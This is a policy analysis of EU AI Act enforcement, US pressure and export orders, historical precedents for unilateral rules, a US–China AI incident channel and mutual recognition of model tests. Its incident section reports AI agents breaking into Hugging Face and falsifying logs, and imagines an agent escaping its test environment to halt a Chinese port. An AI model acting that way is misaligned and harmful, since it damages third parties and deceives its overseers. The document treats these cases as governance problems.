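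European companies have been less keen. Raconteur reports that most put performance ahead of sovereignty, and that France's Thales signed a cloud partnership with Google in May. During the ban, AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* argued that the short-term harm was small because other models were good enough for most work outside cyberdefence. That seems right for June 2026, but the argument would be weaker if Washington restricted every leading American model at once, or if hospitals and banks came to depend on one of them.

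### Trade threats

The US government has also pressured the EU over rules that limit how American companies do business there. In July 2026 the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million for breaching the Digital Markets Act. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports.

The dispute predates the AI Office's powers. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The statement confirmed that the EU would not introduce network usage fees but did not mention the AI Act. Two weeks later the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business. Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301, a US trade law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices.

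Ambassador Puzder's condition for AI, that foreign rules must not stop American companies from outpacing China, is vague enough to apply to almost any rule or to almost none. A duty to report accidents will not decide a race with China, but US officials might see an order to withdraw a leading model as an attempt to decide it. The Commission could therefore expect little US opposition to its information requests and a great deal to a withdrawal order, its strongest measure.

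### Has the pressure changed enforcement?

After the Commission imposed the 2025 fine on Google and Trump made his threat, it announced another fine within a year. This is fairly good evidence that threats do not stop the Commission from penalising American companies. It is weaker evidence that threats do not reduce the penalties, because a regulator that wanted to avoid a trade war could still impose a smaller fine.

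The record of AI Act enforcement up to early December 2026 consists of requests for information, further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported plans for formal proceedings. This slow pace could reflect fear of Trump or a small staff building a careful case. The European Commission had also said in advance that "in one important way, nothing changes in August" because its informal talks with developers would continue.

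The decision to postpone the rules on high-risk systems may reflect American influence, but European companies also wanted more time. Lawmakers did not postpone enforcement of the duties for frontier models, the part of the Act that matters most to the American labs, so if Washington shaped the package, it did not get the concession one would expect it to want most.

Better evidence may come from how the Commission treats similar cases. If it acted faster against Mistral or a Chinese developer than against an American company over the same failing, or put off decisions whenever trade talks became difficult, American pressure would be a plausible reason. Internal documents showing that officials dropped a measure because of a tariff threat would be stronger evidence. Until such evidence appears, the claim that pressure has slowed enforcement of the AI Act is an inference, though a reasonable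 one. The groups that wrote to the Commission in July were evidently worried about this, since they argued that the credibility of the whole regime depends on using penalties in appropriate cases.

### What Washington asks for instead

The US government wants some of the same things from developers that the EU does, but it has mostly asked for them without passing a law. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. After Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering an order under which companies would release such models only "after they’ve been proven safe". CSIS reports that the order Trump issued in June created only a voluntary scheme.

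Under that order of 2 June, developers may give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release. Security officials had 60 days to design a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but ten days after it was issued, Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

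After that, a developer might reasonably hesitate to treat any request from Washington as optional. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. Spencer Fane describes the voluntary framework as coercive in practice. The framework gives the government real influence over releases, but outsiders cannot tell what standard the government applies. On 18 June, several members of the House wrote to Lutnick asking for his criteria for lifting the restrictions and the name of whoever would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

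On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Binding federal duties would need an act of Congress such as the FRONTIER Act, which was still in draft in December.

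None of these voluntary arrangements requires a developer to break EU rules. A company can let CAISI test a model and also send the AI Office a report on it, and much of the work would serve both. Weak federal law doesn't remove developers' duties in the EU, but it gives them no legal reason to meet the same duties in America. An export order, however, can override whatever a developer has agreed with the EU.

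### What holds Washington back

The June order also hurt the United States. American customers lost access to both models along with everyone else, and Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the systems they were working on. AI Frontiers compared keeping the controls in place to telling the company to stop developing future models. Partly for that reason, it expected a quick settlement, and one followed.

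Anthropic cut off Americans as well as foreigners because it couldn't tell them apart in time. If developers learn to verify nationality, perhaps to avoid another worldwide shutdown, a future order could apply only to foreigners and meet much less opposition at home.

Developers also want to keep their European customers. After the G7 lunch, von der Leyen wrote on X that Europe and the United States together make up 70% of the world market, according to Infocom. The EU's own share is much smaller, and Siegmann and Anderljung estimate it at 15% or more of the AI market. Still, a company preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was, would struggle to explain losing the EU market. But Fortune (2026) argues that the share sale gave Anthropic every reason to appease an administration that could turn off its models at will. Investors would dislike losing the EU market or having the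 models turned off, but only the US government had shown that it could impose such a loss overnight.

Not all of the developers want protection from regulation. On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the models returned, it asked for "strong regulation" that applies equally to every frontier developer. OpenAI and Anthropic had both backed the Illinois law, with its yearly audits. A company that has been subject to an order with no stated criteria may find the AI Act's deadlines and rights of reply more attractive than before, though it would presumably still prefer such rules from its own government.

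## When have unilateral rules led to international agreements in other fields?

The United States has often used access to its market to set rules for foreign companies, though American officials object when the EU regulates American AI companies. US laws on oil tankers and offshore bank accounts, and a US deal with Britain on bank capital, each came shortly before an international agreement. The EU achieved less when it tried to charge foreign airlines for their emissions and to control where Europeans' personal data goes. The results were a weak global scheme for airlines and a set of bilateral arrangements for data protection.

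### Oil tankers

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded in August 1990 with the Oil Pollution Act, which required new tankers in American waters to have double hulls, so that a collision or grounding might pierce the outer hull without spilling the oil. The act also phased out older ships on a schedule that would bar most large single-hulled tankers after 2010. Until then, governments had mostly written such rules together at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. According to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), this time "the United States acted unilaterally", and it accounted for about 30% of world oil movements by sea.

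*Oil Tankers & Pollution Laws* (Archer, 1996) describes how the industry resisted the Act. Shell suspended its own shipments to the US mainland, Maersk withdrew its crude tankers, and the clubs that insured 90% of the world's fleet threatened to stop providing cover. Most owners complied. In mid-November 1994, a month before owners had to prove that they could pay for a spill, only 110 tankers had the necessary certificate. About 500 had it by the deadline, and more than twice as many a month later. The only independent owners to leave the American trade altogether were very small or did little business there. A double hull raised the price of a very large tanker from about $85 million to $100 million, yet more than half the ships ordered in the Act's first 18 months had one.

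The US government also proposed an international double-hull requirement to the IMO in November 1990, according to the National Academies, and in March 1992 the IMO added one to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Archer describes the IMO as both following the American lead and responding to the sinking of the tanker Haven off Italy in April 1991. The Act probably explains why governments chose double hulls, and the Haven disaster helps explain why they acted so soon.

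The international rule was close to the American one but more flexible. It accepted alternative designs that protected the sea equally well, such as tankers with an extra deck across the cargo tanks. It also let most existing ships sail until they were 30 years old, whereas the American limits ranged from 20 to 45 years. MarineLink's *Double Hull Update*, based on a report by Coast Guard staff, notes that about 40 American tankers would have needed double hulls sooner under MARPOL than under US law. The US objected to the alternative design and reserved its position on the amendments. In 2002 it declared that its own Act would remain the standard in American waters until it expressly approved the amendments, as MarineLink reported.

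Other countries later moved closer to the American timetable. After the Erika spill off France in December 1999, IMO members twice brought forward the phase-out of single-hulled tankers, in 2001 and 2003. IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers* gives 2010 as the main phase-out date. The American law had set the same main date 13 years before the 2003 change. Under the IMO rules, governments could let some single-hulled ships that passed an inspection sail until 2015 at the latest, and some ships with double bottoms or double sides sail until they were 25 years old.

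The Act's liability rules did not spread in the same way. Congress raised an owner's basic liability limit from $150 to $1,200 per ton and removed the limit in cases of gross negligence. Archer describes the international compensation rules as far less onerous. An owner can buy extra insurance for American voyages alone, but a second hull stays on the ship for every voyage. Similarly, frontier developers can satisfy some rules with a filter for one country, but not rules that affect training.

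### Bank capital

A bank's capital is the money, mainly its shareholders', that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer them. When Latin American countries struggled to repay their debts in the early 1980s, Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital, but it feared that foreign banks with less capital would undercut them. In 1983 it therefore asked for common international requirements. Paul Volcker, who chaired the Federal Reserve, raised this with the central bank governors who met in Basel, Switzerland. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (Amrein, 2024) reports that he suggested a minimum of 5% of assets in 1984 and that the governors rejected it.

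American regulators then tried a smaller group. On 8 January 1987 they and the Bank of England published a joint proposal with a common definition of capital and five classes of risk for a bank's assets, which also covered guarantees and other promises that do not appear on a balance sheet. In the Bank of England's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987), the two sides said they hoped to provide "a basis which other countries can follow". Although they worded this as an invitation, foreign banks with business in New York or London, two of the world's leading financial centres, could expect supervisors to judge them by the new rules.

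Japan joined later that year. The deal had bypassed the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from several countries that had been working on the same problem since the 1970s. Amrein writes that this "fait accompli" greatly accelerated the committee's negotiations. Its members agreed on a common framework in December 1987, and the governors adopted it as the Basel Accord in 1988. The agreement between two countries had led to a multilateral one within 11 months, three years after the governors rejected Volcker's suggestion.

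The Basel Accord required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe assets count for less than risky ones. Suppose a bank has $60 million in business loans and $40 million in long-term bonds issued by its own government. Under the US–UK proposal, the loans counted in full and the bonds at 25% of their value, giving $70 million of risk-weighted assets. Under the Basel Accord, supervisors could count the bonds at zero, leaving $60 million. At a ratio of 8%, the bank would need $5.6 million of capital in the first case and $4.8 million in the second.

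The Accord also had a looser definition of capital. The US–UK proposal concentrated on "primary capital", which excluded ordinary long-term debt that a bank repays after its other creditors. The Basel Accord let such debt count toward the required total, as long as shareholders' funds and disclosed reserves made up at least half. The committee had considered ratios of 10% and 9% before settling on 8%, and most banks already had between 7% and 10%. Many banks therefore needed to change little, though the committee had found French and Japanese banks short of capital.

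This case fits the idea of a unilateral rule least well, because two governments acted together and published a proposal for consultation, not a law. European supervisors had already spent years working out how to weight assets by risk. International banks also wanted common rules, and the Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) describes the initiative as a response to their "growing demands". The Basel Committee's decisions are only recommendations, as Saylor Academy's *Bank Regulatory Capital Requirements* explains, and they take effect through national law. The European Community, for instance, wrote most of the Accord into its own directives in 1989.

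### Tax reporting

Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in March 2010 to find Americans who hid money abroad. It requires foreign banks to report accounts held by American taxpayers. A bank that refuses is taxed 30% on certain payments from the United States, such as interest on American bonds. Few international banks could do without American investments, and governments that protected bank secrecy could not shield their banks from a tax collected in the United States.

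Many foreign banks could not comply because the law in their home countries forbade them to give customers' details to a foreign tax authority. The US Treasury solved this with bilateral agreements. In July 2012 it published a model that France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom had helped to develop, according to FM magazine's *US releases model intergovernmental agreement to fight tax evasion* (2012). Under the model, banks could obey both American law and their own by reporting to their own government, which passed the information to the United States and kept control of what its banks disclosed.

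Other governments then wanted the same information about their own taxpayers. In February 2014 the OECD published a common reporting standard for governments to exchange bank account information automatically. A tax scholar's comment, reposted in the Isaac Brock Society's *OECD's plan for global tax info exchange could be deja vu* (2014), says the standard "more or less tracks" the American agreements, with two differences. The standard covers people according to where they live, whereas the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. It also requires every country that receives information to provide some in return.

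In October 2014, 51 governments signed an agreement in Berlin to apply the standard. About 50 more joined later, including all the traditional tax havens, according to Lukas Hakelberg's book *How the United States Shapes Global Rules against Tax Evasion and Avoidance*. Vermeiren and Lips (2016) argue that the United States, not the EU, led the G20 and the OECD to accept automatic exchange. The international standard had a much wider reach than the American law because it served the tax authorities of around a hundred jurisdictions instead of one. But it had no equivalent of the American law's 30% tax to punish banks that did not take part.

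A country powerful enough to start an international agreement may also be able to ignore it. *Should the United States Adopt CRS?* reports that the United States refused to adopt CRS, the global version of its own law, and that the EU had set it a deadline. Campaigners complain that this refusal makes the United States an attractive place to hide money. A study by Hakelberg and Max Schaub, described in the Tax Justice Network's *The Redistributive Impact of Hypocrisy in International Taxation* (2017), examined whether the United States had drawn financial business away from other secretive jurisdictions. The United States also kept its own tanker law when the IMO's version differed.

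### Aviation emissions

The EU's emissions trading system requires companies to hand over an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU limits the number of allowances, gives some away and lets companies trade them. From January 2012 the system covered the whole journey of every flight to or from a European airport. A Chinese airline flying from Beijing to Frankfurt therefore owed allowances for its emissions over Siberia as well as over Germany.

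American airlines had already sued and lost in the EU's Court of Justice, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). Opposition from governments was harder to overcome. In February 2012 a "coalition of the unwilling", including the United States, China, India, Russia, Japan and Brazil, met in Moscow and drew up possible countermeasures. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *The Conflict over Aviation Emissions* reports that these included international lawsuits, charges on European airlines and a ban on taking part in the EU's system. According to the German Marshall Fund (2012), China forbade its airlines to take part without permission, and the US Senate voted unanimously for a similar bill. China's ban meant that its airlines could not obey both Chinese and EU rules.

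In November 2012 the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents. Foreign airlines that flew between European airports still had to pay, and large ones from objecting countries, such as Cathay Pacific and Japan Airlines, complied. Their compliance is weak evidence that airlines would have accepted the full scheme, because foreign airlines as a group received more free allowances than they needed. They emitted about 9 million tonnes on those routes in 2012 and received about 13 million allowances, according to figures in Sandbag (2013). The low cost also suggests that governments objected less to the price than to the EU charging for flights outside its territory. China and Russia had said in 2011 that the scheme violated other states' sovereignty.

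The EU described its retreat as a way to support talks at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. It wanted a global scheme that would cut emissions more than its own system did and apply to all airlines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Update on Controlling Greenhouse Gases from International Aviation*. In 2016 ICAO adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). Under CORSIA, airlines buy credits only for emissions above a baseline, rather than needing an allowance for every tonne they emit. The credits come from projects that are supposed to reduce emissions elsewhere. The scheme is voluntary for states until the end of 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU ETS Reforms*.

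CORSIA's baseline is now 85% of 2019 emissions. If covered flights emitted 100 million tonnes in 2019 and 110 million in a later year, airlines would have to offset the 25 million tonnes above the baseline, or about 23% of that year's emissions. Under the EU's system, they would need allowances for all 110 million tonnes, some of them free, and the total number of allowances would be capped. CORSIA is therefore much weaker than the original rule and does not meet the EU's first condition for a replacement.

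Supporters of the EU's approach still count CORSIA as a success. *Aviation ETS gaining altitude* (2016), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, says the European system spurred global action. This is plausible, because ICAO had made little progress before 2012, and even then the Carnegie Endowment thought its prospects were dim. The EU's threat to resume charging gave other governments a reason to reach an agreement, but they had less reason to accept a strict one because they had already seen the EU back down.

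In July 2026 the European Commission tried again, proposing to charge from 2029 for emissions from flights that leave Europe for airports within 5,000 km of Frankfurt. That radius includes Turkey and the big airports of the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, India, Brazil or Japan, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes To Extend EU ETS To International Flights Beyond Europe*. Exame's *Nova regra da UE para aviação cobra emissões* (2026), citing a Financial Times report, says the Commission first planned to cover all departing flights, but its transport, industry and trade departments resisted, partly for fear of retaliation. ICAO criticised even the smaller plan, saying it would undermine the global scheme, according to Lecca (2026), in *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East*. ICAO was thus using an agreement that EU pressure had helped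 to produce as an argument against stricter European rules.

### Personal data

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, restricts the transfer of Europeans' personal data to other countries. Under Article 45, the Commission can issue an adequacy decision, which lifts most of the restrictions for a country whose protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Companies there can then receive data from Europe without a separate legal safeguard for each transfer. The Commission makes the decision alone, but usually after long talks in which the other government may change its laws or practices.

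The United States has been the hardest case, because its intelligence agencies can obtain data that American companies hold. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first arrangement, Safe Harbor, in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020. In both cases it objected to American surveillance and to Europeans' lack of legal redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). (The first arrangement dated from before the GDPR, under an older EU law with a similar rule on transfers.)

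The Commission adopted a third decision on 10 July 2023, after President Biden issued an executive order that limited surveillance and created a review court for complaints. The EU's General Court upheld the decision on 3 September 2025 against a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, who then appealed to the Court of Justice. EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) lists the United States among the parties, so the US government has been taking part in a European court case about whether American privacy protection is good enough.

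This shows how much influence bilateral recognition can give a regulator. But either side can easily upset the arrangement. A later president can revoke an executive order, and the Commission can suspend or repeal its decision if American protection weakens. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, calls the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington.

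The arrangements were supposed to be as strict as EU law, but the court twice found that the Commission had accepted weaker protection. The Commission had a reason to compromise because European companies also suffer when data cannot cross the Atlantic. The judges only had to apply the law. The GDPR has changed how some companies behave abroad and what other legislatures enact, but no worldwide agreement on data protection has followed.

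### Four conditions

Four conditions help to explain why the outcomes differed.

| Case | Did the regulator control something others could not do without? | Were breaches easy to detect? | Was there a bilateral route to compliance? | Could the target states retaliate? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil tankers | Yes, American ports | Yes, inspectors can examine a hull | No, the US went straight to the IMO | Little, and mainly shipowners resisted | Global rule, nearly as strict |
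| Bank capital | Largely, New York and London | Mostly, from a bank's accounts | Yes, US–UK, then Japan | Some, but their banks wanted access | Global standard, somewhat looser |
| Tax reporting | Yes, payments from the US | Partly, since a bank that refuses is visible but a hidden account is not | Yes, agreements between governments | Havens could do little; large states wanted the data too | Wider global standard without the 30% tax |
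| Aviation emissions | Yes, European airports | Yes, from flights and fuel | Hardly, and the main objectors did not use one | Yes, and they threatened to | Much weaker global scheme |
| Personal data | Partly, European customers' data | No, surveillance is secret | Yes, adequacy decisions | Yes, but American companies wanted a deal | Bilateral arrangements only |

Control of a valuable market was not enough. Airlines needed European airports about as much as tanker owners needed American ports, but the EU suspended its charge on flight emissions while the United States kept its double-hull rule. Ease of detection does not explain the difference either, since a flight's emissions are much easier to calculate than money hidden in a foreign bank. Bilateral talks helped the bank and tax rules spread, but the tanker rule spread without them.

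The clearest difference between the cases is whether the affected parties could retaliate. The EU charged airlines from countries that could hurt European companies in return, and those countries acted together. The American laws mostly affected shipowners, banks and small tax havens that could not make a comparable threat. Large European states could have resisted FATCA, but they also wanted to catch tax evaders and could use the American system for their own purposes.

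American power explains the five cases just as well, and it may have mattered more than any of the four conditions. The United States led or jointly led all three efforts that produced a fairly strict international standard, and the EU led the other two, so these cases are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

Five chosen cases can't establish a rule. Even if each of the four conditions is either present or absent, they can combine in 16 ways, and five cases cover at most five of those. The conditions also come from the cases they are supposed to explain, so fitting those cases doesn't test them. All five cases are well known because an agreement or a major dispute followed. Many unilateral rules have probably led to neither, and a fair count would have to include them.

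### How frontier AI compares

Frontier developers value access to the EU market but could survive without it. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate the EU's share of the AI market at 15% or more, which is about half the American share of seaborne oil in the 1990s. Tanker owners also couldn't deliver oil to the United States without meeting its rules, while a developer can sell Europe an older or more restricted model. The United States has more leverage because most leading developers are American and depend on its laws, investors and customers. Based on these precedents, a binding US federal law would be a more promising start for a global agreement than the EU's AI Act, at least for developers outside China.

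Regulators can detect only some breaches of frontier AI safety rules. A regulator can see that a company has published no safety framework, much as an inspector can see that a tanker has a single hull. It is harder to tell whether the company follows the framework inside its own laboratories, just as it is hard to detect secret surveillance. A rule about frontier AI would spread more easily if compliance left evidence that an outsider could check, such as test results that another evaluator could reproduce.

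Governments have hardly any bilateral route yet. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent of an adequacy decision, which would let the Commission accept another country's safety rules in place of the EU's. The US–China channel covers reporting dangerous incidents but not developers' duties. Governments could expand these arrangements faster than they could change the size of a market.

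The condition on retaliation is the least favourable to the EU. The developers it most needs to regulate are based in the two countries that led the resistance to its aviation charge, and the US government has already threatened tariffs over the EU's digital rules. Frontier AI is therefore closer to aviation than to tankers. The main difference is that airlines and their governments fought the EU together, while OpenAI and Anthropic have supported some binding rules at home. In this, the two companies are more like the international banks that asked for common capital requirements in the 1980s, but not all developers agree with them, and Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice.

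Frontier AI also lacks an established international body with the technical expertise to turn one country's rule into a common one. In four of the five cases, such a body (the IMO, the Basel Committee, the OECD or ICAO) was already working on the subject before the unilateral rule appeared. Data protection, the fifth case, had no comparable world body and is the only one that produced no global standard. The UN's scientific panel on AI can supply evidence but has no mandate to write rules.

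The tanker case also benefited from an existing treaty that could be amended quickly. Under MARPOL, the 1992 changes would take effect on a fixed date unless more than a third of the parties objected, so they did not need each government's ratification. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, by contrast, requires every Party to accept an amendment. Even if most governments came to favor the EU's safety duties, they could not use that convention to adopt them quickly.

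The absence of an agreement in December 2026 is still weak evidence that the AI Act will not lead to one, because the AI Office had been able to enforce its rules on frontier developers for only four months. The Basel supervisors took 11 months to respond to the US–UK deal, and the IMO took about a year and a half to follow the Oil Pollution Act. More than four years passed between FATCA and the Berlin signing, and about as long between the EU's first aviation charge and CORSIA.

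## How can unilateral rules and bilateral agreements on AI work together?

Governments reached common rules on bank capital and tax reporting partly by first settling the details in bilateral talks. AI regulators could do the same. Bilateral agreements could give regulators information that their own laws can't force foreign governments to share, but regulators would still need those laws to impose obligations on companies.

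Governments could use domestic law to collect information to share through an incident channel, accept each other's safety tests, or open their markets only to countries that oversee their own developers. In December 2026, the incident channel existed at least on paper, and a network of public testing institutes was working on common methods. Tying market access to another country's oversight was still only a proposal.

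### The US–China incident channel

During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first talks in the United States in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel for these talks.

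ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House wrote that the two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI) and meet again "by November 2026". The Chinese text is almost identical, but it uses "AI" and puts the next meeting "in November 2026". Both texts include only one sentence on the incident channel.

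Those two sentences set no deadline and do not mention the companies whose models would cause the incidents. The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor asking who will sit at each end of the line.

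The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leads the US side of the talks with China. On 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He did not say whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

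Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not gone into definitions (Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*).

Officials were to hold their own round of talks on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether they did. HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險*, a survey of US–China relations at the start of December, covers tariffs, chips and the coming G20 summit in Miami but does not mention the meeting. The leaders' conversation might count as the exchange both governments had promised for November, but it did not settle how the channel would work.

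### From a developer to a foreign government

Each government needs the domestic reporting duties for AI companies that Paul Triolo described to VOA before the two can agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thought a likely trigger for notification would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If agents did to a Chinese company what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July, the incident would meet Triolo's trigger but might not be serious enough to meet Chan's.

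Suppose a developer in California is testing an unreleased model. An agent built on it escapes the test environment, breaks into the computers of a port operator in Ningbo, China, and stops the cranes for six hours. Nobody is hurt. The table follows this invented incident from the developer to the Chinese government, under the law as it stood in December 2026.

| What has to happen | Does anything require it? |
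|---|---|
| The developer notices what its agent did | Only indirectly: California makes large developers publish how they identify critical incidents |
| The developer tells California | Probably not, because the state's definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm |
| The developer or California tells Washington | No: no federal law requires a report from the developer, and California may pass on the reports it receives but does not have to |
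| Washington decides that the incident is serious enough to notify | No: the two governments have published no threshold |
| Washington notifies Beijing | No: the published texts set no duty to notify and no deadline |
| Beijing warns other ports and tells Washington how it will respond | No: the published texts do not mention it |

California's definition has one exception that might apply here, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that falsified its logs, as the agents in the Hugging Face case reportedly did, could meet that test. Otherwise, a developer could keep the whole matter to itself without breaking California law.

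Beijing would probably first learn of the attack from the port. It would know that someone using American servers had stopped the cranes, but not that it was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted by The Straits Times, worries about this case because it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not attacked on purpose. Washington could help a lot by calling Beijing within hours, but it can only do so if the developer has already told someone about the accident.

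The EU's AI Office might hear from the developer before Washington does. If the developer intends to sell the model in Europe, and if the Commission is right that the developer's duties start with the main training run, the Code of Practice could require a first report within days. The office could not simply forward that report to Beijing, because Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only under arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. The best information could therefore end up in Brussels, outside the channel between Washington and Beijing.

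Domestic law could close most of these gaps. Congress could word the incident-reporting duty in the draft FRONTIER Act so that it covers an unauthorised break-in that injures nobody. China would need an equivalent duty for its own developers. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has suggested mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He opposes slowing AI down, so incident reporting has some support among people who reject stronger measures.

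Companies may be reluctant to report incidents if their government can pass the details to a rival power. An account of how an agent got through a network's defences would also help others attack that network. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A reporting law could limit what the government may pass on, for instance to the time of the incident, the systems affected and the fact that it was unintended. This would be enough to prevent a misunderstanding, but the other side would not learn how to avoid similar incidents.

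### Accepting another country's tests

An incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, argues that the next subject for the US–China dialogue should be what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). Some governments have already done some work on this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to Christoph, the network includes the US but not China, and its other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK.

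The network grew out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to work on common testing methods, and later that year they jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Members of the network have also run joint exercises to find out why two teams can get different results from the same model. This cooperation does not oblige developers to submit models or regulators to accept another country's findings.

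Christoph proposes a modest next step, a common format for evaluation reports. Each report would include a standard summary of:

- the exact version of the model that the evaluators tested;
- who the evaluators were and what access they had, from sending the model questions to examining its internal workings;
- how they tried to draw out its dangerous capabilities;
- which statistical tests they used;
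- which hazards they covered, and the known limitations of the work.

With a common reporting format, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could read a report written for the AI Office and decide whether it met local requirements. Without one, each government designs its own template, and a developer that sells in five jurisdictions prepares five reports. Christoph would let evaluators keep using different methods, since one method may find a danger that another misses.

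He describes the goal as letting results count across borders "without full mutual recognition". The difference lies in how much one regulator takes on trust from another:

| Arrangement | What the second regulator accepts | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Common report format | That the report contains the agreed information | Whether the testing was good enough, and whether the risk is acceptable |
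| Mutual recognition of tests | Also that the foreign evaluator was competent and independent, and tested the right model properly | Whether the risk is acceptable |
| Mutual recognition of certificates | Also the foreign regulator's conclusion | Little, except in an emergency |

Drug regulation is an example of the middle arrangement. The EU and the United States accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but each decides for itself whether to approve a drug. The same division would suit frontier AI, because governments may agree that a model can help someone build a weapon and still disagree about what precautions are enough. The EU could hardly offer more, because it does not approve models before release and so has no certificate for another country to recognise.

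At the G7 summit in June, von der Leyen suggested an approach closer to certificates. She said that aircraft are tested before they fly, and that the United States and the EU, as leaders in flight safety, could also lead on AI (Infocom). Their aviation safety agreement has been in force since 2011, and under it each relies heavily on the other's certification of aircraft and parts. Manufacturers therefore avoid most of the cost of having the same product certified twice.

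Aviation also shows the risk of relying on another regulator. European authorities had largely accepted American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The European regulator then assessed the redesigned aircraft itself and cleared it about two months after the American regulator did. Mutual recognition continued, but European authorities did more of their own checks.

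AI regulators have more reason than aviation regulators to be careful about relying on each other's tests. An aircraft design stays much the same for years, and engineers have long experience of how aircraft fail. An AI developer can update a model every few weeks, so a report on last month's version may not describe the one now on sale. Regulators would have to agree on how large a change requires a new test, and tell one another when a test they had relied on turned out to be flawed.

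When one institute accepts another's test instead of repeating it, it also loses a second chance to catch a mistake. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a good evaluation misses a dangerous capability 20% of the time. If two institutes test the model independently, both miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the second relies on the first, the figure is 20%. Real institutes using similar methods would probably share some blind spots, so a second test would help less than this example suggests. The money the second institute saves is worth more if it funds a different test, for example of another hazard or in another language, than if it is cut from the budget.

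The main practical obstacle is a shortage of evaluators. Christoph notes that few are qualified and that formal standards lag behind evaluation methods. He wants the AI Office to set minimum conditions for outside evaluators, including independence and depth of access, and to create a simple accreditation that a new evaluator could complete within six months. The EU would be acting unilaterally, but other regulators would find it easier to trust a report if they knew what its author had to prove to be accredited.

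Christoph expects this approach to work best in countries that import AI. Countries that want their own AI industry may prefer their own testing rules, even at higher cost, because testing builds local expertise. The United States and China are both in the second group, so mutual recognition would probably begin among countries that have few of the developers it is meant to cover.

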